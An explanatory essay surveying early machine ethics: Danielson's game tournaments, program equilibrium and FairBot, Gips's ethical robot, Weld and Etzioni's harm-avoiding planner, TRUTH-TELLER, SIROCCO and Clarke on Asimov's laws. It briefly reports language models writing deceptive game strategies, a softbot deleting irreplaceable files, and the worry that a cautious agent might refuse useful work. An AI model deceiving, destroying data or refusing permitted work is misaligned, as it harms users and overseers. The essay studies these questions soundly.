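Axelrod's results also depended on which programs competed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes anniversary tournaments held in 2004 and 2005. In the one most like Axelrod's original, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty, and a program called Adaptive Pavlov won. Adaptive Pavlov played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, so it could not identify and exploit unconditional cooperators. According to the encyclopedia, it won only because its designer had correctly guessed that few unconditional cooperators would enter.

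The size of the payoffs matters too, even when their order stays the same. In the population of unconditional cooperators, maximizers and conditional cooperators above, conditional cooperators beat the maximizers if they outnumber the unconditional cooperators. If the reward for cheating a cooperator rises from 3 points to 10, they must outnumber them by more than eight to one. The reciprocal cooperator's lead over the maximizer does not change, because both collect the 10 points.

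Danielson's reciprocal cooperator is therefore the sturdier of the two agents, as long as it can tell whom it is dealing with. In a population of only reciprocal cooperators and maximizers, where every agent reads the others perfectly, even a few reciprocal cooperators outscore the maximizers. If each reciprocal cooperator misjudges its partner one time in ten, they do better only when they make up more than an eighth of the population. If each misjudges its partner one time in three, they don't do better at any share. People often misjudge strangers, so the result for perfect reading applies better to programs that can read one another than to people.

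Elder's deeper objection was that Danielson assigned numerical payoffs to outcomes without showing how to compare different kinds of benefit, such as the pleasure of cooperating and the pride of managing alone. This matters most where the argument depends on exact amounts, as in the eight-to-one ratio. The prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order in which the players rank the outcomes, but such benefits can change that order too. For someone who enjoys cooperating enough, sending the parcel is already the best move, so there is no dilemma.

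Payoff tables also leave out everyone who isn't playing. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and a tournament would score this as a success even though their customers pay more.

### Programs that read programs

Danielson's transparent game now has a mathematical theory. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

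The simplest cooperative program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. When both traders submit it, each gets 2. A trader who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, even without a court or future dealings. Danielson's selfsame cooperation of 1988 works in nearly the same way and has the same weakness, since a harmless difference in wording prevents cooperation.

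Players may not reach a particular outcome just because it is stable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game survives when programs replace moves, because a player can submit a program that ignores its opponent and always makes the same move. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation between selfish players possible but not the only rational choice.

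Later versions, instead of comparing texts, search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows how two such programs can avoid the loop in which Al waits for Betty and Betty waits for Al. Let *p* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of *p*, each program will find it and cooperate, so *p* will be true. The programs' system of logic can prove this. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" can also prove *p*. So a proof of *p* exists, and given enough time to search, both programs find it and cooperate.

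This proof-based approach gives Gauthier's conditional cooperator the coherent definition that Danielson's code did not. It also defeats Eve, the cheat who hid a copy of Al's rule in her program, because no sound proof can show that she will cooperate when she won't. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, named the proof-seeking program FairBot. The quarrel over the moral monster returned with PrudentBot, a rival program described in the same paper, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

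Proofs are hard to find for programs of realistic size, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* has each agent infer what the other's code means and respond to that. These inferences can be wrong, so the agents are closer to Gauthier's translucent people than to Danielson's transparent programs.

### Agents that learn

Other researchers built morality into the reward an agent learns from. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi studied agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, a utilitarian agent's was the sum of both players' payoffs, and a deontological agent received a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

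With the parcel traders' payoffs, an agent earns the most utilitarian reward by sending the parcel every time, since each one adds a point to the total. This makes it an unconditional cooperator, which a selfish learner can exploit. An agent given the deontological penalty is not penalised for defecting against a partner that has just defected, so it can protect itself. It still has a reason not to cheat the partner that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would cheat.

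In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same three researchers used rewards of this kind to train a small language model (about two billion parameters) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral behaviour carried over to other simple games. None of this answers Danielson's question, because a reward for acting morally gives the agent a motive that he wanted to do without, though that motive is an advantage for someone who only wants a machine to behave well.

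It is unclear how far results from such small games apply elsewhere. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) argues that the simple strategies and environments in models like the repeated prisoner's dilemma severely limit how general the conclusions can be. The paper instead gives agents a theory of mind, an ability to infer what others believe and want.

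Language models can also write the competing programs, which comes close to Danielson's original tournament. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read one another, both in pairs and in evolving populations. They also tested how well the models could predict what a program would do. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, others maximized their own payoff, and others were deceptive. Danielson had worried in 1988 about the deviousness a tournament might bring out and had to ask his readers to supply it, whereas the language models produced deceptive strategies without human competitors.

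## What did Gips propose for an ethical robot?

Gips, who taught computer science at Boston College, assumed that people would want ethical robots and asked what a programmer would have to put into one. Danielson, by contrast, asked whether a selfish program has any reason to become moral. Gips presented *Towards the Ethical Robot* in May 1991, a year before Danielson's book, and MIT Press printed an expanded version in 1995. The paper, which Gips called speculative, sets out a research programme. He built no robot and wrote no software for it.

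Gips presented his proposal at a workshop in Florida on "android epistemology", the study of what possible machines could know, believe and want, and how they might act on it. Dietrich and Downes (1992) report in *The Second International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition* that the organizers admitted only 40 researchers, mainly from computer science, philosophy and psychology. Much of the argument was between supporters of traditional AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, and their critics. These critics included connectionists, who train neural networks, and supporters of situated cognition, who think that intelligence depends on dealing with real surroundings.

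Gips dismissed Asimov's Three Laws as "laws for slaves" and looked instead at what philosophers have said people ought to do. He considered in turn how consequentialist, deontological and virtue theories might run on a computer.

### Adding up the good

Gips's consequentialist robot would need four things:

1. a way to describe the current situation
2. a way to generate possible actions
3. a way to predict the situation that each action would produce
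4. a way to score a situation for how good it is

The robot would predict and score the result of each action, then take the action with the highest score. Gips admitted that prediction would be extremely difficult, but he placed the ethics in the scoring. A robot burglar would also have to describe a house, think of ways in and predict where each would lead, but it would count different results as good.

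For the scoring, Gips gave a general formula:

∑ *w*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> measures how well person *i* fares in the predicted situation, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that person's weight. The robot multiplies the two for each person and adds up the results. In Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, *p* is pleasure minus pain and everyone has the same weight, but other weights produce other moral outlooks.

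Suppose a program of this kind advises Nina, who has a car and a free evening. She can take her friend Omar to a concert or drive her neighbour Pat to see Pat's sister. Pat has been ill for months and rarely gets out. The scores, which are illustrative and don't come from Gips, show how much better off each person would be than if Nina stayed at home.

| | Nina | Omar | Pat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
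| **Visit** | 1 | 0 | 5 |

An egoist counts only herself, an altruist counts everyone except herself, and a utilitarian counts everyone equally. The last scheme in the next table gives extra weight to whoever is worst off at the start, here Pat. Gips mentioned it in response to the objection that utilitarianism can be unjust because it may raise total happiness at the expense of an unfortunate few.

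| Scheme | Weights (Nina, Omar, Pat) | Concert | Visit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 | Concert |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | Visit |
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 6 | Concert |
| Worst-off first | 1, 1, 3 | 10 | 16 | Visit |

With only two actions, some of the four schemes have to agree, but small changes to the story can make those schemes give different answers. If Omar would hate the concert and end up a point worse off, the visit would win by 6 to 5 under equal weights, while the egoist would still go to the concert. If Nina were the one who had been ill, she would get the triple weight, and the concert would win by 22 to 8 under the worst-off-first scheme. The altruist, who gives her own feelings no weight, would still choose the visit.

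"Worst-off first" is also compatible with many weights, so it doesn't help a programmer choose between 1.5 and 3. The program recommends the visit only if Pat's weight is above 1.8, so at 1.5 it would send Nina to the concert.

Gips suspected that most people give more weight to the well-being of people they know. He asked whether his readers would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. If each life has the same *p*, weighting everyone equally requires the sacrifice, and anyone who refuses gives the relative at least twice the weight of a stranger.

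A program also needs a list of the people to include. Gips asked whether women, strangers, foreigners, and people of other races and religions count as persons, then asked the same about people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Leaving someone off the list, even by accident, has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, as an egoist does to everyone else.

### The measurement problem

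Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in consequentialist theories, though he wrote that at first glance they seem the most scientific and the easiest to put into a robot. A program would have to predict people's pleasure or well-being in a form that can be added, or at least compared, across people, and he did not see how a program could do this.

Pat might be stoical and give a 5 to an evening that Nina would score as a 10. On Nina's scale, equal weights would then favour the visit by 11 to 10. The program uses only the product of *w* and *p*, so doubling Pat's score has the same effect as doubling Pat's weight. A robot can therefore have equal weights and still favour people who describe their feelings strongly, and nobody could find the bias by reading the weights.

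Gips's scheme also leaves out probability, unlike Good's principle of expected utility, because the robot predicts only one situation for each action. If there is a 30% chance that Pat will be too ill to go out, the visit is worth 3.5 points to Pat on average instead of 5. The altruist should then choose the concert, by 4 points to 3.5. A robot that used only the most likely result would still recommend the visit.

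This gap is easier to fix than the measurement problem. A programmer can add probabilities to the formula, and a robot can check its forecasts against what happens, but it has no similar way to check whether Pat's 5 is the same size as Nina's.

### Ten rules and their exceptions

Gips thought that deontological theories offered more hope. His main example was a list of ten moral rules from *Morality* (1988) by the philosopher Bernard Gert:

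1. Don't kill.
2. Don't cause pain.
3. Don't disable.
4. Don't deprive of freedom.
5. Don't deprive of pleasure.
6. Don't deceive.
7. Keep your promise.
8. Don't cheat.
9. Obey the law.
10. Do your duty.

A robot that follows these rules has to recognize when an act counts as deceiving or cheating. This is hard, but the robot doesn't have to add one person's pleasure to another's, and it can often recognize such acts without a complete forecast of everyone's well-being.

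But the rules can conflict. Gips imagined a robot that makes a promise and then realizes that keeping it might cause someone pain. The usual remedy is to treat the rules as prima facie duties, but a program then needs a way to tell which duty is weightier in each case. Gips also noted that philosophers disagree about whether some conflicts have any solution. If there are true dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, even a perfect program would sometimes have no right answer.

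Gert's test for exceptions allows someone to break a rule only if an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing that violation. Anyone else who breaks a rule may be punished. Gips called the test reasonable but "tough to implement".

Suppose the care robot has promised a patient not to tell his daughter that he is skipping his heart medicine, but its duty as a carer is to get him help. Gert's test requires the program to consider what would happen if everyone knew that robots break such promises. Some patients would get help in time, but others would stop telling their robots anything, and the robots would miss problems that they now hear about. Comparing these results takes much of the forecasting and weighing that made the consequentialist robot so hard to build, so the program avoids that work only when the rules agree.

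Gips mentioned a much shorter alternative to Gert's ten rules, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, in the version that tells people to act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. Making a promise with the intention of breaking it fails this test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe promises. Gips asked whether all of Gert's rules follow from the categorical imperative, but he did not try to derive them. He expected the categorical imperative to be difficult to program.

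Utilitarians sometimes reply that such rules are only shortcuts that save people from working out the consequences each time. Deontologists deny this, and Gips illustrated their position with the Ten Commandments, where the ban on adultery has no exception for cases in which adultery would produce more pleasure than pain. The dispute affects how a programmer should design a robot to act when it has time to calculate the consequences. If the rules are only shortcuts, the robot should break one when it can reliably predict a better result, but if they are more than that, the better result may not justify breaking it.

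### Training a good character

Philosophers disagree about which virtues matter most, and Gips listed several answers. Plato and other Greeks named four main virtues (wisdom, courage, temperance and justice), Thomas Aquinas added faith, hope and love, and Arthur Schopenhauer named only benevolence and justice. A programmer could turn any of these lists into instructions, such as "act justly". Gips observed that modern writers often do this, which changes a virtue theory into another set of rules.

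He found a closer match with computing in Aristotle, who held that people acquire moral virtues by practice: "It is by doing just acts that we become just". Gips thought this fitted the connectionist approach to AI. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network responds to examples in the desired way, without anyone having to write down the principle behind them. Gips wrote that both Aristotle and the connectionists emphasize perception and training over abstract theory. He referred readers to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had written about moral knowledge from this point of view in 1989.

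Gips did not take the comparison further by saying what the examples would be or who would decide which acts in them were just. Aristotle gave lawmakers the job of training citizens in good habits, and a network's trainers would have similar power over it. If they marked every act of obedience as just, they could train a robot to behave much as Asimov's laws require, making it the kind of slave Gips wanted to avoid.

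Later evidence suggests that practice works better when combined with reasons. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, examples of good conduct improved a Claude model much more when the assistant in them also explained its reasons. A language model is a neural network, so this is a fair test of training by example, though not of Aristotle's full account of character.

### Moral saints and advisers

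Utilitarianism applies to every choice a person makes. Gips pointed out that a strict utilitarian about to eat in a restaurant should ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children in Ethiopia. He added that the same person should skip the cinema and give the ticket money to a charity that inoculates newborn babies. Critics object that such a theory does not suit "creatures like us", a phrase Gips took from the philosopher Owen Flanagan.

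Gips suggested that robots might be suited to living as moral saints. Few people can do this, but a robot has no desire to go out for dinner or a film. If someone could program a robot to behave ethically, a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands and release them to help people. But Gips wondered whether we would like the result, and quoted the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions.

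The doubt is justified. A robot that never tires would keep repeating a mistake, and thousands of robots with the same program would all make it. An error in their weights could therefore affect everyone they meet, whereas a person who gives Pat too little weight lets down a few neighbours. The robots also own little that they could sacrifice. A household robot that followed utilitarianism strictly might give away its owner's dinner money, which is presumably why Gips had a government or a philanthropist pay for the saints.

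Gert's rules would produce a much less demanding robot. Seven of the ten begin with "don't", and a robot that did nothing would obey those seven. The robot would have to act only when a promise, a duty or the law required it. That would make it easier to live with, but a charity that wanted robots to help people would have to give them duties as well as prohibitions.

Gips suggested that a robot able to reason about ethics might serve best as an adviser, telling people which action would be best and why. The adviser could show Nina both tables and how its recommendation depends on the weight she gives Pat. She could then disagree with the weight or correct the program's estimate of how much Omar likes music. A saint acting alone would not have the chance to be corrected before it acted.

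The demand for reasons affects which theory to use. A program that adds up weighted scores can display the sum, and one that follows Gert can show which rule it applied. A neural network trained on examples of just acts may give the same advice but be unable to show the reasons for it. This approach, which Gips linked with Aristotle, is therefore the least suited to the job he thought might be best for the machine.

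### Would a well-behaved robot be ethical?

Gips illustrated his paper with a picture of a robot before and after it becomes ethical, and asked whether the robot could ever earn its halo. He compared this problem to Searle's "Chinese room", the question of whether a computer that can hold a conversation in Chinese understands Chinese. Searle's question leads to the old problem of how we know that other people have minds, since we can observe only their behaviour. Gips thought the corresponding problem in ethics is free will. Perhaps a creature must freely and consciously choose to do right to be called ethical, and a robot only follows its program. But he also asked, without answering, whether a person's free will is essentially different from a robot's.

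The answer depends on his three families of theory more than he acknowledged. A utilitarian judges an act by its results, so if the robot brings Pat a meal, the act is right whatever goes on inside the robot. Kant thought an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. A virtue theorist would ask whether the robot has a settled disposition to care about people like Pat. Someone could therefore accept that the robot does the right thing but deny it the halo without mentioning free will.

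Pat gets the meal either way. For someone with a practical motive, Gips's question matters mainly when the robot does wrong and people have to decide whether to blame it, an issue Dennett considered in the case of HAL.

### Ethics as an algorithm

Gips also hoped to learn about ethics itself. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that "a person doesn't really understand something until he can teach it to a computer". Philosophers have written many books about particular ethical systems, but Gips thought these systems often lack the detail a program needs. Researchers in language and vision had the same problem when theories that seemed well worked out were too vague to implement.

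His own formula supports this in a small way. Utilitarianism sounds complete when stated as "maximize everyone's happiness", but writing it as a sum requires a weight for each person, a measure of well-being and a list of who counts. Gips found all three in dispute. These disputes were old, but anyone writing the formula has to confront them. Danielson's conditional cooperators, with their endless loop, are better evidence for Gips's hope.

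Gips also hoped that people who build such systems would learn to behave more ethically themselves. He offered no evidence for this, and it does not follow, because someone can find a gap in Gert's rules and still break promises.

He also wondered whether philosophers were the right people to ask. In the expert systems of the time, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a physician, and wrote the specialist's knowledge into a program as rules. Gips suggested that one might follow Mother Teresa around, ask why she did what she did, and program her reasoning. The idea is attractive because she had to decide real cases. But choosing her assumes a view of good conduct, and people who think the poor need political change more than charity would choose somebody else.

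### The two companion papers

Gips called the robotic approach a new field, alongside the philosophical study of how people should behave and the psychological study of how they actually behave. He named two other papers at the workshop as important first steps in the new field.

In *A Conscience for Pinocchio*, the psychologist Jack Adams-Webber and the computer scientist Kenneth Ford described a "computational model of ethical cognition". Gips wrote that it was the first actual computer system of this kind he had heard of, and that it was based on work in psychological ethics. He was right to qualify the claim, since Danielson had offered readers working programs three years earlier, although those programs played games and did not model how people think about right and wrong.

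Adams-Webber's other research suggests what the model may have contained. He worked on personal construct theory, which holds that people judge themselves and others by paired opposites such as generous and stingy. Psychologists study this by asking someone to list people they know, usually including themselves, and sort everyone on the list by each pair in turn. Adams-Webber had also worked with Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist who had left the Soviet Union in 1974 and written a book called *Algebra of Conscience*. Lefebvre's equations calculate the probability that a person will do something from the person's self-image and how the action looks in light of it. Both titles include the word "conscience", which makes a connection likely but doesn't prove one.

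If the program did work this way, it predicted moral judgements without testing whether they were correct. Such predictions would be useful to a care robot, which needs to know how a patient will react to a refusal or a broken promise. But as with Good and Card's estimates of what consultants value, somebody would still have to decide whether the robot should act on the predicted judgements.

Gips said only that Umar Khan's paper, *The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems*, offered a variety of interesting ideas for designing and implementing ethical systems. The autonomous learning in its title raises a problem that Gips's own robot mostly avoids. Someone can inspect a fixed set of weights before the robot leaves the factory, but a machine that keeps learning by itself may change its behaviour afterwards, so its makers cannot rely on that inspection alone.

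Ford later edited the workshop's book, *Android Epistemology* (1995), with the philosopher Clark Glymour and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes. It included Gips's and Khan's papers but not the one on Pinocchio, the only one of the three to describe a working system. A reviewer for the magazine Mediamatic was mostly favourable, but called two chapters "slightly substandard", one on whether machines are capable of moral consciousness and the other on whether they can make aesthetic judgements. The reviewer did not name the authors, though the chapter on moral consciousness was probably Gips's or Khan's. The reviewer also complained that the book paid too little attention to how much autonomy people would grant machines.

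The editors published a revised collection, *Thinking About Android Epistemology*, in 2006. McCarty (2022), in *android epistemology*, reproduces its table of contents, which includes neither Gips nor Khan but lists a new chapter on ethics, Joseph Emile Nadeau's "Only Androids Can be Ethical".

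## Which programs of the 1990s dealt with harm or ethical cases?

Adams-Webber and Ford's model and Danielson's game-playing agents date from the 1990s, when researchers in two other branches of AI also wrote algorithms for problems that an ethical robot would face, though they were not trying to build one. Some worked on planning and wanted software that could carry out an order without doing damage along the way. Others studied how lawyers and ethicists argue from one case to another. Around the same time, Clarke examined Asimov's stories to find out whether any set of laws could control real machines.

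### Orders that do damage

In *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. They gave two examples of machines that cause harm while obeying orders. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

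Weld and Etzioni's agents rely on a planner, a program that takes a goal and a list of possible actions and searches for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. One way to make a planner safer is to give it a measure of how good each outcome is, as Good and Gips had suggested for their machines. Weld and Etzioni objected that such a planner must look for the best plan, and in the worst case has to examine every possible plan. Their planner instead accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking its constraints.

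The main constraint is called "dont-disturb". To stop the softbot from deleting files that have no copy on tape, a user writes:

```
dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* can be any file. The condition is therefore that *f* is either on tape or still on the disk. Call the condition *C*, and let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the state of the world when the agent receives its order and *W*<sub>j</sub> the state after its action number *j*. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every *f* and every *j*,

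if *C* is true in *W*<sub>0</sub>, then *C* is true in *W*<sub>j</sub>.

For a document called paper.tex, which starts on the disk with no copy on tape, the possible states are:

| State | On disk | On tape | Is *C* true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| After copying it to tape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After copying and then deleting it | No | Yes | Yes |
| After deleting it without copying | No | No | No |

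Whenever the planner tries out a new action, it works out the circumstances in which that action would break a constraint. Deleting paper.tex would do so if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

1. **Disavow** the problem, if the action only brings about something that was already so at the start. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex exists at the start.
2. **Confront** it, if the action does harm only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. This doesn't apply either, since deleting a file always removes it.
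3. **Evade** it, by making another part of the constraint true. The planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to tape.
4. **Refuse** the action and look for another way to free some space.

So the agent either copies the file before deleting it or leaves it alone. If it can free the space only by destroying uncopied files, it refuses the user's order, as a robot under Asimov's First Law would refuse an order to hurt someone. The check is fast. Its running time grows with the number of changes the action makes multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint. Here there is one change and there are two terms.

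The constraint forbids only new violations. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can contradict itself. However, the constraint protects only what was there at the start. If the softbot downloads a valuable document halfway through its plan, *C* was false for that document in *W*<sub>0</sub>, so the softbot may delete it.

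### Cleaning up afterwards

A permanent ban is often too strict. For example, a softbot has to uncompress old mail files to search them, which is acceptable as long as it compresses them again afterward. For such cases Weld and Etzioni introduced a weaker constraint, "restore", which applies only to the final state. If the condition was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

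The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds cleaning jobs. Some of these jobs make new messes. For example, wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the robot must sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall. If a job is impossible, the planner abandons it and tries the next.

This method can fail when there are two ways to reach the goal and only one of them leaves a permanent mess. The planner doesn't consider tidiness in its first phase, so it may choose the messy way and then be unable to clean up. Letting it reconsider that choice could mean searching through every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, which they thought was because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. A softbot can compress a file again, for example. This is less true of dealings with people, since a care robot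 that tells the daughter about the missed pills can't make her forget.

### Degrees of harm and harm through inaction

The dont-disturb constraints always override the user's orders, which always override the restore constraints. A robot with a dont-disturb constraint against revealing its owner's confidences would therefore keep quiet even about heart medicine, as it would under Waldrop's scheme.

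The constraints also don't distinguish small losses from large ones. Deleting one worthless draft breaks the tape rule just as deleting a thousand finished books does, so the agent may not delete the draft to make room for copies of the books. Weld and Etzioni knew that some losses are legitimate, since making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and that the difficulty is deciding how many to allow. They considered adding a constraint to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But to find the plan that uses the least, the agent might have to examine every plan, which is the computation they had set out to avoid.

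Weld and Etzioni left out most of the second half of the First Law, on harm through inaction. Computers already had a primitive version of it in the confirmation message shown before deleting all your files. Weld and Etzioni suggested adding a name to each constraint, so that an agent could prevent violations by a particular user, such as Sam, or by everyone. They warned that an agent that doesn't know what Sam is trying to do might tidy up while Sam is still working or undo something Sam wanted, and they expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might even refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent, which is close to Moor's later worry about the First Law.

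All the guarantees depend on the usual assumptions of planning research at the time: the agent has complete and correct information, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni called weakening the first two their most important open problem.

### Comparing dilemmas about the truth

A planner can protect a file because somebody has already decided that the file matters. Many moral problems arise before that decision, when people have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. LaChat had called this the problem of casuistry, and in the 1980s medical ethicists revived casuistry as a method. One of them, Carson Strong, proposed listing the principles and options in a case, finding a clear example in which each option would be right, and then asking which example the case most resembles.

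McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, described a program that makes the comparison in Strong's last step. Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short essay on how they are alike and different. It works from a network that people code for each story, and does not read the story itself. The network contains the people involved, their relationships (from a list of about 80), the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The reasons all fall under four headings based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

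In one pair, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, and he wonders whether to say so. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers in mid-season that the star player is three months too old. The program works in four phases:

1. **Alignment** matches similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. Both count as fairness.
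2. **Qualification** labels how strong each reason is.
3. **Marshalling** selects the points worth making. When two cases are broadly alike, the program starts with what they share and then argues over the differences.
4. **Interpretation** turns the result into English.

The labels for the two fairness reasons are:

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between the parties | High | Average |
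| Duty between the parties | High | Average |
| Rests on a principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| How critical the consequences are | Average | Average |

The program treats one reason as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of the other labels and lower on none. Victor's reason is therefore stronger. If his reason had been selfish, neither would have been stronger, because the program, unlike Gips's weighted sum, cannot weigh trust against altruism.

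The program's finished essay gives reasons on both sides but doesn't advise either man. Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth in one respect, because his client relies on him. Terry's case is stronger in others, because he would set an example to children, has little to gain from silence, and has no selfish motive for honesty, whereas Victor may hope that honesty will win him future business.

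The program handles a more extreme pair of dilemmas differently. In one, Josh meets a wanted murderer he recognizes, who has killed two of his three ex-wives and asks where the third lives. When the program compares Josh with Victor, it starts with the fact that a life is at stake in Josh's dilemma. It treats the two as hard to compare, and its output doesn't cover who has the better case for honesty.

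### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade 22 comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, from 1 to 10. The program had written 20 of them, about randomly chosen pairs. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The graders knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. In another test they graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor's case with different cases. The average grades were:

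| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, Victor against 5 others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human average combines two texts with very different grades. One received the highest average grades of all, between 8.8 and 9. The other must have received about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on all three measures.

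McLaren and Ashley called the program "somewhat successful", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Two human texts are too few for a comparison, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. McLaren and Ashley also thanked five people for taking part in the evaluation, including Strong, whose procedure had inspired the work. The graders' criticisms may be more useful than their grades. Several complained that the program's output never included "what if" questions, such as whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague. Some also thought its general headings hid differences, for example by grouping professional status and money together as "benefit".

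The grades also don't measure the coding that people did by hand. A person who codes Victor's relationship with his client as one of high trust has already identified what matters most about it. The program can then apply the rule that trust strengthens the case for honesty, but it could not have identified the trust from the story itself.

### Principles defined by their cases

McLaren and Ashley's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes), had a much larger supply of cases. It searches opinions from a board that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States set up in 1954 to advise on how its code of ethics applies to particular situations. The seven-member board has now published more than 650 opinions. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presented an early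 version, and McLaren published a full account in 2003.

The program depends on an idea about how principles get their meaning. An extensional definition lists examples, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on for prime numbers, instead of stating the property they share. After studying hundreds of opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) proposed that the people who decide ethics cases define principles extensionally over time, because each explanation ties an abstract principle to particular facts. They called this "operationalizing" the principle.

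Suppose an engineer inspects a block of flats under a promise of confidentiality and learns that the wiring is dangerous. An engineering code may require engineers both to protect the public and to keep clients' secrets, without specifying what to do when these duties conflict. An earlier opinion from the board may have dealt with a secret about a faulty bridge, but a search for "wiring" would miss it. A program that has recorded which facts led the board to apply which provision is more likely to find it.

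An engineer or student describes the new case in a restricted language, and SIROCCO returns past cases and code provisions that may bear on it. Since two people can describe the same events differently, McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to keep descriptions consistent, and their 1999 experiment tested how much small changes in a description affected the first stage of the search. In 2000 they compared the program with rival methods that didn't use the links between principles and facts, and SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately. This is good evidence that the links carry information, but not that the program can tell right from wrong, because its task was to find what is relevant to a decision rather than to make one.

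That restraint was deliberate. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) asked how machines could support people in ethical reasoning or, more ambitiously, replace them, and described the task as one of the hardest in AI. The paper points out that principles are too abstract for a program to deduce answers from them with formal logic, and that philosophers do not agree on which theory is best. A program that delivered verdicts would have to take sides in that dispute, while one that finds a precedent about a faulty bridge leaves the engineer to decide whether the wiring is really similar.

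### Clarke's doubts about laws

Clarke published his analysis of Asimov's laws in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994, in *Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals. Besides the deadlocks and badly worded orders described earlier, he found that the laws' main terms were ambiguous. A robot has to tell an order from a casual remark. It also has to know what harm is. In one story, a mind-reading robot decides that disappointment is harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. A robot also has to know who is human. A manufacturer could leave the First Law unchanged and still make a robot dangerous by defining humans as only those with a certain accent or skin colour.

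Better definitions would not remove the need for judgement. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so roughly that it knocks the breath out of her. As worded, the First Law forbids both injuring her and leaving her there. In other stories robots must decide whether to obey a child or a criminal, and whether to harm one person in order to save several.

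Asimov himself added a law in 1985, ranked above the others, that forbids a robot to harm humanity. Clarke thought this made judgement harder still, since a robot can see an injured person but not an injured humanity. He then worked out what else the stories take for granted, and added several laws (paraphrased here):

- A robot may not act at all unless the laws govern its actions.
- A robot must obey robots that rank above it, though human orders come first.
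- A robot must protect the robots that rank above it before it protects itself.
- A robot must perform the duties it was programmed for, unless a higher law forbids it.
- A robot may not help to design or make another robot unless the laws will govern that one too.

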